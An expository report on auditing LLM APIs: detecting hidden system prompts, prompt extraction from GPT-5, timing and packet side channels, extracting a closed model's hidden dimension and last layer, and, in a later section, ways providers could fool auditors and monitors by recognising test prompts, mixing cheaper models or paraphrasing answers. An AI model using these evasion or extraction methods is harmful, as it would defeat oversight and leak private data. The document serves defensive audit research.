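A provider might want to hide an instruction to write at length, since customers pay by the token. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, found that such instructions could make answers more than ten times as long with little loss of accuracy. A customer can't detect this from length alone, because they don't know how long the answer would otherwise have been. The test in the paper therefore sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with an added instruction encouraging a longer answer. This might lengthen an honest service's answer from 100 tokens to 1,000, but lengthen the answer of a service that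 already hides such an instruction only from 1,000 to 1,150, because a second such instruction has much less effect.

On four open-weight models, the test had an average detection rate of 85.1% and a false-positive rate below 2%. It flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. A provider could get the same effect by fine-tuning the model, so a flag doesn't prove there is a hidden prompt.

### Counting the input tokens

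Extra input tokens on a bill, like those some resellers reported, can come from hidden text or from false counting. Sending messages of different lengths helps distinguish the two. Suppose a customer sends a 10-token message and the bill lists 210. A fixed hidden prompt adds the same amount every time, so a 1,000-token message should be billed as about 1,200. If the excess grows with the message, the more likely causes are inflated counting, a different tokenizer or a component that expands the prompt.

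A small excess of tokens is normal. xAI tells developers that its endpoints add predefined tokens to requests, so the reported count can differ from the one its tokenizer gives. A count with no excess isn't conclusive either, because according to Anthropic's *Token counting*, the company may add tokens automatically and doesn't bill for them.

Token counts also help check an accusation of model substitution, because a system prompt can make an unchanged model look like a different one. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to models without changing the weights. Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model 67% of the time, compared with 53% for Zhu and colleagues' rank test and 7% for Wang and colleagues' own test. Their test offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and records which one the model picks.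 This choice depends less on the system prompt than the model's text does. If an endpoint fails a test of its text, passes the test of its tool choices and charges for unexplained tokens, a hidden prompt is a better explanation than a different model.

### Getting the hidden text out

In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) describes sending GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's endpoint and getting back the correct date, 15 August 2025. When he added his own system prompt, "speak french", GPT-5 gave the same date in French. No model can learn today's date in training, so hidden text must have included it.

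Working out what else the text contained is harder. Another user, Tommy Hughes, got GPT-5 to output a longer prompt, which set a default "oververbosity" of 3 out of 10. Willison couldn't reproduce the result but suspected it was accurate, because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. However, a model asked for its system prompt may invent a plausible one or recite one it memorised from prompts leaked online, and GPT-5's training data could have included that earlier leak.

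When Willison asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity setting, it answered "about 3/10". This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the question supplied the unusual word and a low number is a natural guess for a model that writes concisely. Asking about a made-up setting, such as "overformality", would be a useful control. If GPT-5 gave a value for that too, its answer about oververbosity would be little evidence that the setting exists.

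The developers' forum provides better support. The prompt in *TO OPENAI* has the same date as Hughes's and shares a passage beginning "You are an AI assistant accessed via an API". It also includes an instruction to avoid heavy formatting. Another developer in the thread complained that GPT-5 wouldn't put code in code blocks without a specific system prompt. One user could have copied the text from another, but the complaint is about behaviour we would expect if the model had been given that instruction.

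The same check works for later versions. A prompt that a user attributed to GPT-5.2 in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* bans emojis and stock phrases such as "Great question". An investigator could count how often these appear in ordinary answers, although a low count might also be due to training.

### The words on DALL-E 2's signs

Words that a product adds to a prompt can also appear in the images it generates. In 2022, Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". It drew a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". A similar prompt for pixel art produced a woman with a sign that read "FEMALE". A press report in the AI Incident Database cites these images as evidence that DALL-E 2 was silently and randomly adding words to prompts to make its pictures more diverse.

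The test works because the prompt ends in an unfinished sentence. If a hidden component adds "black" to the end, the model receives a request for a sign that says "black", and draws one. Training on more varied photographs could explain why the people in the pictures were diverse, but not why their signs named their race or sex. The model could have copied the words from a photograph of a real sign, though those more often carry slogans or warnings.

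Suppose a demographic word would appear on one sign in 500 without rewriting and on one in ten with it. One such sign is then 50 times as likely if OpenAI is rewriting prompts, and two independent ones are 2,500 times as likely. This calculation works only if the investigator counts every image, and people tend to share the surprising ones. A fairer test would generate perhaps 100 images from the same prompt and report them all. Repeating the test with "a wooden sign that says" would show whether the added words depend on the prompt mentioning a person.

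OpenAI disclosed the rewriting with the next version. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that ChatGPT rewrites a user's text to get better pictures and to enforce the company's rules, for example by removing the names of public figures. If a user asks for a named politician and gets a picture of a stranger, the rewriting is an obvious possible cause, but the image model might also have failed to draw a likeness. The rewritten prompt would show whether ChatGPT had removed the name.

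## What do response times, network traffic and token probabilities give away?

Two products can return the same words at different speeds because their hidden components differ. A program that calls an endpoint can record when each piece of an answer arrives and how large it is. Security researchers call such clues side channels because they leak information through timing, packet sizes or metadata rather than the answer's content.

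### Splitting up the response time

A language model reads the whole prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, measure the two stages separately, as the time to first token and the time per output token. Together with the length of the answer, they give the approximate response time:

response time = time to first token + number of tokens × time per token

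If the first token takes 0.4 seconds and the model then writes 200 tokens at 0.02 seconds each, the answer takes 0.4 + 200 × 0.02 = 4.4 seconds.

Suppose the same question takes 5.2 seconds the next day. A web search could have added 0.8 seconds before the first token, the model could have written 240 tokens instead of 200, or a larger model could have taken 0.024 seconds per token. All three give the same total, so the investigator has to measure the terms separately. This is easy if the endpoint streams its answers. If it doesn't, the investigator can limit the answer to one token, so that the response time is little more than the time to first token.

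| Term | What can raise it | What can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | A long hidden prompt, a retrieval step, a classifier, hidden reasoning, a queue | A prompt cache, a smaller model |
| Number of tokens | Instructions to write at length | Instructions to be brief |
| Time per token | A larger model, slower or busier hardware | A smaller model, quantization, speculative decoding |

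A delay can have several causes, so the investigator has to vary the conditions. If a delay before the first token disappears when web search is turned off, a retrieval layer probably caused it. An unusually fast refusal can point to a classifier.

### Auditing prompt caches

A provider that caches the opening of a prompt shortens the time to first token for later prompts that begin the same way. Some providers announce this, but others may not, and those that do may not explain which customers share a cache. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024.

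Their prompts were 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. The chance that two such prompts share even their first 15 tokens is below one in 10²⁵, so nobody else's request could have put them in a cache. The researchers asked for one-token answers and collected 250 timings from each of two procedures:

- **Cache miss:** they sent a new random prompt and timed the response.
- **Likely cache hit:** they sent a random prompt between one and 25 times, so that the provider would store it, and then timed a final prompt that began the same way.

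The hit is only likely because a provider with several servers may send the final prompt to one that hasn't stored the opening.

If there is no cache, both procedures produce the same distribution of times. Gu and colleagues checked this with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two distributions in the expected direction:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

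Here F(t) is the share of responses that arrived within t seconds. If 80% of the likely hits and 10% of the misses arrived within 0.2 seconds, the gap there would be 0.7. The researchers reported caching only if the p-value was below 10⁻⁸, which requires a D of at least about 0.27 with 250 timings per procedure. They also interleaved the two procedures in random order, so a busy period on the servers would tend to slow both.

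The tests began with identical prompts from one account. If these showed caching, the next tests used prompts that shared only the first 95% of their tokens, then two accounts in the same organisation, and finally accounts in different organisations. A test with 25 storing requests used about 34 million prompt tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts. Seven of them shared at least one cache among all their customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. Anthropic shared its cache only within an organisation, as did OpenAI for its chat model GPT-4o mini. Both companies had documented this limit, so the match is good evidence that the method works.

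A negative result is less reliable. DeepSeek had a cache, and its responses included the number of tokens read from it, so Gu and colleagues knew they were getting hits. But the hits were no faster than the misses, so the timing test didn't detect the cache. Some of the other eight providers where the test detected no cache may also have had one.

The side channels in this section also put other users' privacy at risk. A fast response from a shared cache can reveal that someone else recently sent a similar prompt. After Gu and colleagues reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or inferred the topics of encrypted conversations with 28 models from packet sizes and timing.

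### What the cache revealed about an OpenAI model

OpenAI's shared cache belonged to text-embedding-3-small, an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. OpenAI had not published the model's architecture. Embedding models can be encoders, in which the calculation for each token depends on the whole text, or decoders, in which it depends only on that token and the ones before it.

If someone changes the last word of a prompt, an encoder has to redo its calculations for every token, while a decoder can reuse cached calculations for everything before the change. Gu and colleagues got faster responses for prompts with the same beginning and different endings, so they concluded that the model is a decoder. This conclusion assumes that the model is a transformer, the standard design for language models. They also confirmed that changing the ending changed the numbers the model returned,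 which ruled out a simpler cache that returned old answers to similar prompts.

Based on the timings, the researchers also suggest that OpenAI had several servers with separate caches and assigned requests to them at random. In one series of 25 identical requests, six responses took less than 0.04 seconds and the others took at least 0.076. The test detected this caching only when the researchers sent each prompt 25 times before the final request.

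### Speculative decoding

Providers can speed up a large model with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This is much faster than having the large model write them one by one. The system keeps the draft up to the first token the large model rejects, then starts again from there. Engineers usually design the technique to leave the large model's answers unchanged, so a test that compares the text with the large model's own output wouldn't detect it. But predictable passages are ready several tokens at a time, so they come faster than surprising ones.

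In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) tested whether three releases of GPT-4 answered easy requests faster than harder ones. They timed the first 100 tokens of answers to easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program to check for prime numbers. The June 2023 release was equally fast on both. A later preview of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on the easy requests, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on the easy requests.

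The comparison is between two kinds of request to the same model, so a generally faster server wouldn't explain the result. OpenAI had very probably added a technique whose speed depends on the text. Carlini and Nasr could not tell which one, since several methods save work on easy tokens.

Packet sizes can provide further evidence. A packet is the unit in which a network carries data, and it may contain one token or several. Carlini and Nasr first tried to distinguish two prompts to Claude 3 Opus by packet timing alone, and succeeded only 60% of the time. But Anthropic's endpoint wrapped each token in about 150 bytes of formatting, so a packet's size indicated how many tokens it held. When they used the sizes to work out how many tokens had arrived at each moment, their accuracy rose to 100%.

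A server can also group tokens for other reasons, such as to send fewer packets. To test for speculative decoding, an investigator could request a predictable answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, and an unpredictable one, such as 100 random numbers. Speculative decoding should produce larger groups in the predictable answer, whereas grouping for other reasons should look much the same in both.

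### The rhythm between tokens

The gaps between tokens may also help identify a model. Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, ran 16 open-weight models, with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, on one graphics card. They recorded the gaps on the machine itself and then between packets that travelled from Qatar to Sweden. The table gives averages and standard deviations in milliseconds for five of the models:

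| Model | Between tokens, same machine | Between packets, Qatar to Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 ± 0.4 | 57 ± 101 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.2 ± 0.6 | 125 ± 187 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0 ± 0.6 | 124 ± 184 |
| Granite 3 MoE 3B | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 131 ± 201 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 ± 0.7 | 176 ± 306 |

On the same machine, larger models in a family were generally slower. But the 3-billion-parameter Granite model was slower than Llama 3 8B, so speed is an unreliable guide to size when the models have different designs. Hardware affects speed even more. When Alhazbi and colleagues ran the models on an ordinary processor, the average gaps grew to between 20 and 140 milliseconds.

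Over the internet, the two larger Llama models became almost indistinguishable by their average gaps between packets. Distance alone doesn't fully explain this, because a constant delay postpones every packet equally and leaves the gaps unchanged. The gaps for these five models grew by a similar factor, about 18 to 20, which suggests that each packet carried many tokens.

Alhazbi and colleagues trained a neural network on 36 features of the traffic, such as how bursty it was and how packet sizes varied with timing. They tested it on ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral through the companies' websites. The average F1 score was 85% on traffic from a different day, 74% when they trained the network in Qatar and tested it in Sweden, and 71% through a virtual private network.

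These scores are far better than guessing among ten models, but most of the errors were between models from the same company, which are often the ones a customer worried about substitution needs to tell apart. Like other closed-set classifiers, this one would also misname any model not on its list.

### What survives a real network

Over long distances, packet sizes preserve more of the pattern left by speculative decoding than timing does. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 3 8B with speculative decoding on a server more than 1,500 miles from the client. To measure how much of the pattern survived, they tested whether a classifier could tell which of 50 known questions had produced an answer. At a temperature of 0.3, it was right 77.6% of the time from packet sizes and 14.4% from timing, compared with 2% for guessing. At a temperature of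 1, where the answers varied more, the figures fell to 24% and 4.8%.

When Wei and colleagues simulated a heavily loaded server, accuracy from timing dropped from 14.4% to 6.4%, while accuracy from packet sizes stayed at 77.6%. They altered only the timings, so the packet-size result could not have changed. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether packet sizes are less sensitive to load, though it is reasonable to expect that they are.

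The largest collection of such traffic comes from Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts to ten open-weight models 100 times each, and their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. In a smaller analysis, they compared different types of evidence:

| Evidence | Accuracy using only this evidence | Accuracy using everything else |
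|---|---|---|
| Bursts of packets in one direction | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% | 96.3% |

All the evidence together gave 95.7%, so leaving out the separate timing measures didn't lower the result. But the burst measures also include some timing, such as how long each burst lasted.

The classifier may be recognising the software around a model as well as the model itself. It easily separated two models built on the same Qwen3-14B base, and its most common mistake was to confuse two models with different architectures. Each model's smallest burst was also nearly the same size in every response, with eight different sizes across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that metadata in the stream could be one reason. If the metadata included the model's name, for example, a longer name would make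 the messages larger. A provider that substituted another model could keep the original name in the metadata, and the classifier might then miss the change.

To test realistic conditions, the researchers varied the prompts, the temperature and the number of models. Adding instructions around each prompt cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature cut it to between 75% and 88.8%. With 20 models on the list instead of five, accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 92.2%. But they ran the models on their own server and did not vary its load or its distance from the client, so the best evidence on real networks is still the drop from 85% to 74% between Qatar and Sweden.

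### Load, distance and padding

A busy server can disturb response times more than the network does. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.987 between answer length and response time for every model on their own machine. For GPT-4o on OpenAI's endpoint, the correlation was only 0.370, so length explained about 14% of the variation in response time (0.370²). The time per token varied more than twofold even without the extreme values, while the network delay varied by about 30%.

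An investigator can reduce this problem by sending comparison requests throughout the test. Zhang and colleagues sent one every minute and took the median of five, which improved their results most on a day when conditions had changed. Some endpoints also report the server's processing time, which excludes network delay. Gu and colleagues found this figure at more than half of the providers they tested, often in an undocumented field. Because the provider reports the figure itself, it is weaker evidence against a provider that might be cheating.

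Old timing profiles can also become unreliable. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on four models' timings and tested them for a month. The classifiers for Claude kept working, while the one for GPT-4 gradually got worse. The one for GPT-3.5 worked for about a month, then suddenly did no better than chance. OpenAI had probably changed how it served GPT-3.5, but the model itself may have stayed the same.

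Providers can hide packet sizes by padding packets with meaningless bytes. In Wei and colleagues' tests, adding up to 48 random bytes cut accuracy from 100% to 27% on the system that was easiest to recognise, but made the content of each packet five to eight times larger. Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes removed the signal completely but made the content 230 times larger.

Padding hinders customers less than it hinders eavesdroppers, because customers can read their own responses and ignore the extra bytes. Sending tokens in larger groups affects both. When Wei and colleagues combined the output of 20 steps on their servers, accuracy fell from 65% to 9.2% on one system and from 100% to 52% on another.

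Timing is strong evidence when the investigator can turn the suspected cause on and off at random, as in the caching audit, because load and distance then affect both sets of requests alike. An investigator who compares one company's servers with another's has no such control, which is why GateScope treats its gateway response times only as supporting evidence. If an endpoint sold as Llama 3 8B suddenly generates text twice as fast, the provider may have switched to a smaller model, bought better hardware or introduced speculative decoding. An equality test on the answers would be a better check of whether the model has changed.

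### Measuring a closed model from its probabilities

Token probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions without any timing. Before a model chooses a token, it summarises the text so far as a list of numbers. The length of this list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights to give a score for every token in the vocabulary:

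z = W × g

Here g is the list of d hidden numbers, W is the table of weights and z is the list of scores. A model may have 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only a few thousand hidden numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently.

Suppose a model has two hidden numbers, a and b, and gives its four tokens the scores a, b, a + b and a − b. One prompt produces the scores (1, 0, 1, 1) and another produces (0, 1, 1, −1). Every other set of scores must be a combination of these two, as (3, 2, 5, 1) is three times the first plus twice the second. An outsider who collected hundreds of sets would find only two independent patterns and could conclude that d = 2.

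In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues applied this idea to real models. They put the scores from many prompts in a matrix and estimated its rank, the number of independent patterns. Rounding errors add faint false patterns, so they looked for a sharp drop in strength and counted only the patterns before it. For five of six open-weight models, the result was within one of the true dimension. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model effectively used only 757 of its dimensions.

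Commercial endpoints don't return the full list of scores, but some returned the log probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers used these two features together to reconstruct the missing scores. They found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage. They also recovered the whole last layer of both models, in a mathematically equivalent form, for less than $20. OpenAI had approved the extraction of these layers and helped confirm that the method worked. The researchers found the dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. According to Gu and colleagues, 2024 work by Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta also showed that token scores and log probabilities leak this kind of information.

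The hidden dimension often correlates with a model's total size, but it doesn't determine the number of layers or parameters. If an endpoint's dimension changed from 4,096 to 2,048, the provider would almost certainly have substituted a different model. An unchanged dimension is only weak evidence that the model is the same, because fine-tuning and quantization normally preserve the dimension and unrelated models can share it. Babbage and the open-weight model Pythia 1.4B both have a dimension of 2,048.

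After Carlini and colleagues reported the method, OpenAI and Google changed their endpoints to block it or make it more expensive. Such restrictions protect trade secrets but can also remove evidence that auditors use. OpenAI kept some log probabilities available, so log-probability tracking still worked on its endpoint in 2025, because it needs the values for only the few most likely tokens.

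## Can a provider defeat an outside audit, and what proof would prevent it?

OpenAI and Google restricted their endpoints to protect trade secrets, but a provider could also withhold information or alter its answers to pass an audit. Most published tests assume the provider isn't trying to do this.

### Ways to mislead an auditor

A provider could recognise auditors' questions and answer them with the advertised model while serving everyone else a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues call this benchmark evasion. It threatens every test with fixed or repetitive prompts, including identity questions, LLMmap's eight questions, benchmarks and Model Equality Testing. A monitor that sends the letter "x" every hour is just as easy to recognise. If the provider recognised every test question, the power of these tests would fall to their false-positive rate, because the auditor would be comparing the genuine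 model with itself.

The rank-based test is harder to recognise because it sends ordinary questions once each, but Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider that knows how the test works and reroutes the prompts most likely to expose it.

A provider could also use the cheaper model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from their 8-bit copies. Model Equality Testing easily detects a complete swap, but when 20% of the answers came from the copy, it flagged the mixture only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-positive rate. API-TAIL is better at detecting small shares. Mixing also saves the provider less, because substituting 20% of answers cuts computing costs by at most 20% and requires keeping both models running.

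Rewording answers can hide a model's style. In *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) had a second model rewrite the answers of nine small models. The rewriting cut LLMmap's success rate at identifying each model from 90–100% to 5–45%. The answers kept nearly the same meaning, with an average similarity of about 0.96 out of 1. Running a second model on every answer costs money, so this method suits a company hiding its supplier more than one cutting costs. An auditor could respond by collecting reference answers that a model has reworded. Paraphrasing did not defeat the style classifier that Sun and colleagues trained.

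Sampling settings can disguise a quantized model. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, studied a test that measures how unlikely an endpoint's tokens are, on average, under the genuine model. When they adjusted the quantized model's temperature so that this average matched the expected value, the test did little better than chance. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider that keeps its temperature secret can also blame that setting for a low benchmark score.

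Lastly, a provider can return less information. Without log probabilities, auditors cannot use log-probability tracking or measure a model's hidden dimension. They can still use B3IT, which needs only text.

### Is anyone doing this deliberately?

None of these studies reports catching a provider evading an audit. Cai, Zhu, Kurian and their colleagues all simulated evasion on systems they controlled. The audits of resellers did find endpoints that seemed to run the wrong model, but those endpoints failed the tests, so their operators either didn't try to evade detection or tried and failed.

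The closest documented case of deliberate concealment is a Fable 5 safeguard that Anthropic originally meant to keep invisible. Anthropic disclosed it in the system card, so the company was not trying to cheat auditors, but the case shows that a large company can build a component that is hard to detect from outside.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that evasion is rare, because if a provider evaded an audit, the auditor would report that the endpoint had passed.

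### The limits of black-box evaluation

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that random testing misses some hidden behaviour, whatever statistical method the auditor uses. The proof concerns a model that behaves differently when an input meets a hidden condition. A product whose router or classifier reacts to certain requests has the same structure.

Let ε be the probability that a test question meets the condition, and δ the probability that a request in real use does. L is how much more harmful the answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the condition holds. A passive evaluator sends m random test questions and then estimates the average harm in real use. For any method of estimation, the average error in the worst case is at least:

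(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

While mε is at most 1/6, this is at least 5δL/24, or about a fifth of the extra harm in real use.

Suppose a product always gives harmful answers when the condition holds and never otherwise, so L is 1. The condition holds for half of a customer's requests (δ = 0.5) but only one test question in 1,000 (ε = 0.001). With 100 test questions, mε is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.11. The auditor's estimate of the harm rate would then be off by at least 11 percentage points on average for at least one of two products, this one or a completely safe one.

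The proof compares those two products, which answer identically unless the condition holds. There is a 90% chance that none of the 100 questions meets the condition. In that case, the auditor sees the same answers from both products and cannot tell them apart. Sending more questions helps, but the auditor would need thousands to be fairly sure of meeting the condition even once.

An adaptive evaluator chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Srivastava's worst case for this evaluator is a condition so random that every question has the same chance ε of meeting it. The lower bound is then:

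(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

This result is much weaker. With ε at 0.001 and 100 questions, the bound is only about 0.0002, because a condition this random is also rare in real use. Srivastava has to assume that only someone with a secret cryptographic key can construct the requests that meet the condition in order to make it common in use but impossible to find by clever questioning.

How far the passive result applies to real products depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the answers show no trace of the condition when it isn't met. This fits a router fairly well because the ordinary model handles the other requests as usual, although timing or metadata may still reveal that a router exists.

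The other assumption is that the condition is much rarer in tests than in use. Auditors can often prevent this by choosing topics deliberately, so the assumption fits better when a trigger depends on something they can't vary. For example, if a provider reroutes requests only from accounts it has flagged, an auditor with an unflagged account has an ε of zero, whatever they ask.

Srivastava also warns that the proofs concern worst-case models, and do not imply that typical models have hidden conditions.

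### Attestation from secure hardware

A provider that cooperates can give evidence about how it produced an answer, so the auditor doesn't have to infer this from the text. One such method is attestation, which uses processors that isolate a program so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. Cai and colleagues built an endpoint for Llama-3-8B this way:

1. A protected processor starts the serving software in an isolated virtual machine and opens an encrypted channel to a graphics processor with similar protection.
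2. The hardware computes a hash of the startup files. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. One of those files contains a program that checks the rest of the disk.
3. The serving software checks the hash of the model's weights and creates a key that identifies it to customers.
4. The hardware signs a report that includes the startup hash. The customer checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the published software, and uses the key to confirm that the connection leads to this machine.

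The protection slowed a busy server only slightly. With 64 simultaneous requests, the endpoint's throughput fell by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. With a single request, it fell by 15.4%. The wait for the first token grew by 9% to 16%.

Customers still have to trust the chipmaker's signing keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). Customers or independent experts must also be able to inspect the serving software, because a hash is of little use if nobody knows what the program does.

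The weights can stay secret, but then the hash shows only that the provider is using the same weights each time. To link those weights to a published safety test, the evaluators would have to record the hash of the model they tested.

According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Google uses attestation in Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, and Anthropic published a scheme with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025. A company can use attestation hardware to keep customers' data private without publishing the hashes that customers would need to check the model.

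### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs do not depend on a chipmaker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. After answering a request, it produces a proof of the statement:

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the answer, F is the calculation the model performs, W is the committed weights, x is the prompt and r is the random seed for sampling. To make the proof, the provider's software expresses the calculation as a large set of equations, commits to the intermediate values, and answers random challenges about them. A provider that used other weights would almost certainly fail a challenge. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the answer can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights.

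The calculation has to be exact, so the usual rounding differences between servers are a problem. Most systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) made such a version of Qwen2.5-32B, and its most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The proof covers only the whole-number version, so it applies to the answers customers receive only if the provider serves them that version.

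In November 2026, researchers from Anthropic and several universities released FlashProve, an open-source prototype. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could reveal a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to cut costs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. Three systems from that month compare as follows:

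| System | Model | Proving time | Compared with running the model | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters) | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 70–95 times | 18.8 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41–50 times | 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | about 570 seconds for one reply | about 103 times | 8 MiB |

These proofs take far less computing than they did recently. Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2025 that zkLLM, an earlier system, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. An auditor could afford that for occasional checks, but a provider probably couldn't absorb a 41-fold increase in computing on every request.

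The systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the single most likely token to follow a passage, and does not check random sampling. If a provider cuts an answer short, the result still passes as a valid shorter answer. Sable covers every token, the sampling and where the answer stops. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that they would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits open-weight models.

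Some researchers reduce computing time by checking only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all of a model's intermediate values and then reveals those along a chosen path. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM's proof took 388 seconds. A single check can miss a violation off that path, so it gives a weaker guarantee.

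FlashProve-Next also relies on samples, but it checks the model as the provider actually runs it, allowing for normal rounding errors. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong and the proof checks k random parts, the chance of catching at least one error is:

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

If 10% of the calculation is wrong, ten checks would catch it 65% of the time. A provider can retry in secret until a false proof passes, so FlashProve-Next makes 315 checks by default. Even then, its guarantee covers only providers that get at least half of the calculation wrong, so a provider that skips just under half of the work on every answer might pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the resources for each proof.

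FlashProve, Sable and FlashProve-Next are research software. The start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 to sell zero-knowledge proofs of inference, according to noze, which describes its benchmarks as alpha results on a single graphics processor.

### Rerunning the model with a shared seed

An auditor who has the weights can rerun a request and compare the results. The results should match exactly if both sides use identical hardware and software that removes the usual variation. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 graphics processors, with no differences. The scores differed slightly between H100 and older A100 processors.

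Token-DiFR, the main method in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, allows for such differences. It uses the fact that the randomness in sampling comes from a seed, a number from which a program generates all its "random" values. Two programs with the same seed generate the same values. The method has four steps:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a seed, and the provider generates an answer with it.
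2. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model, which gives a score to every possible token at each position.
3. The auditor adds the random values from the shared seed, multiplied by the temperature, and notes which token comes out highest.
4. The auditor calculates how far the provider's token falls below that one, and averages this gap over many tokens.

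In symbols, the gap at one position is:

gap = (ℓ[a] + T × g[a]) − (ℓ[p] + T × g[p])

Here a is the auditor's token, p is the provider's, ℓ is the model's score, T is the temperature and g is the random value.

The customer-service system in Hydari and Iqbal's example has scores of 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating, 1.0 for asking for clarification and −1.0 for denying the request. If the temperature is 1 and the seed gives random values of 0.2, 1.4, −0.3 and 0.5, the totals are 2.7, 2.75, 0.7 and −0.5, so the auditor expects "escalate". Rounding might explain why a provider returned "look up", whose total is only 0.05 lower, but the gap of 3.25 for "deny" is far too large for rounding to explain.

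Honest providers matched the auditor's token more than 98% of the time. This leaves a dishonest provider much less freedom than an equality test, which accepts any answers with the right overall distribution. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit copies almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens. It also resisted the temperature adjustment that defeated the test of average surprise.

Smaller changes took more evidence to detect. Detecting lower precision in the model's working memory generally took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the standard version of the test could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when the auditor's hardware and software matched the provider's, but not when honest providers used different graphics processors.

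The provider does no extra computing. The auditor has to run the model, but processing a finished answer is typically three to five times faster than generating one. The auditor needs the weights, the settings and the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions. The provider must not choose the seed after seeing the results, or it could search for one that makes a cheaper model's answer pass.

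Karvonen and colleagues released software for vLLM, a popular serving program, and tried the method on commercial endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to 0, which removes the need for a seed. Outsiders can already use the method this way on any open-weight model. For a closed model, only the company or an auditor with access to its weights could use it.

The Activation-DiFR method can detect a 4-bit copy of a model from only two tokens, because the provider also sends a compressed record of the model's internal values. But that record doesn't show that the model wrote the text. A provider could write an answer by other means, run it through the genuine model and send the resulting values. This would save little, since the provider would still have to run the genuine model on every answer.

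### What a proof of the weights leaves open

A perfect proof of the weights would be equally valid for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though their classifiers differ. It would also have been valid during the Grok incidents, which were caused by an altered prompt.

In Solberg's formula, x is the whole prompt the model receives. A customer who knows only their own message can't check the proof if the provider has added secret instructions. FlashProve-Next handles this by including the hidden prompt in the provider's commitment. The customer can then verify that the provider used the committed prompt, but can't read it.

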